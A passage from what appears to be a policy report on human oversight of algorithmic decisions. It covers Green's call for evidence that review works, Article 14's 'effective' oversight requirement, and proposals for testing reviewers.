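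No study discussed here has compared such hearings with checking a screen, so it is unknown how much better they are. A company could find out by giving a random half of the people it flags a call before the decision, then comparing the number of wrong decisions in each group.

Green would still allow human review, but he wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they rely on it. None of the rules in the table requires numerical evidence of this. Article 14 comes closest, because it requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and a maker could support a claim of effectiveness with a seeded test of trained reviewers. Regulators could say before December 2027 whether they expect such a test. If they don't, a company can meet the requirement on paper with a training certificate and an override button, without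 any evidence that its reviewers would use the button.
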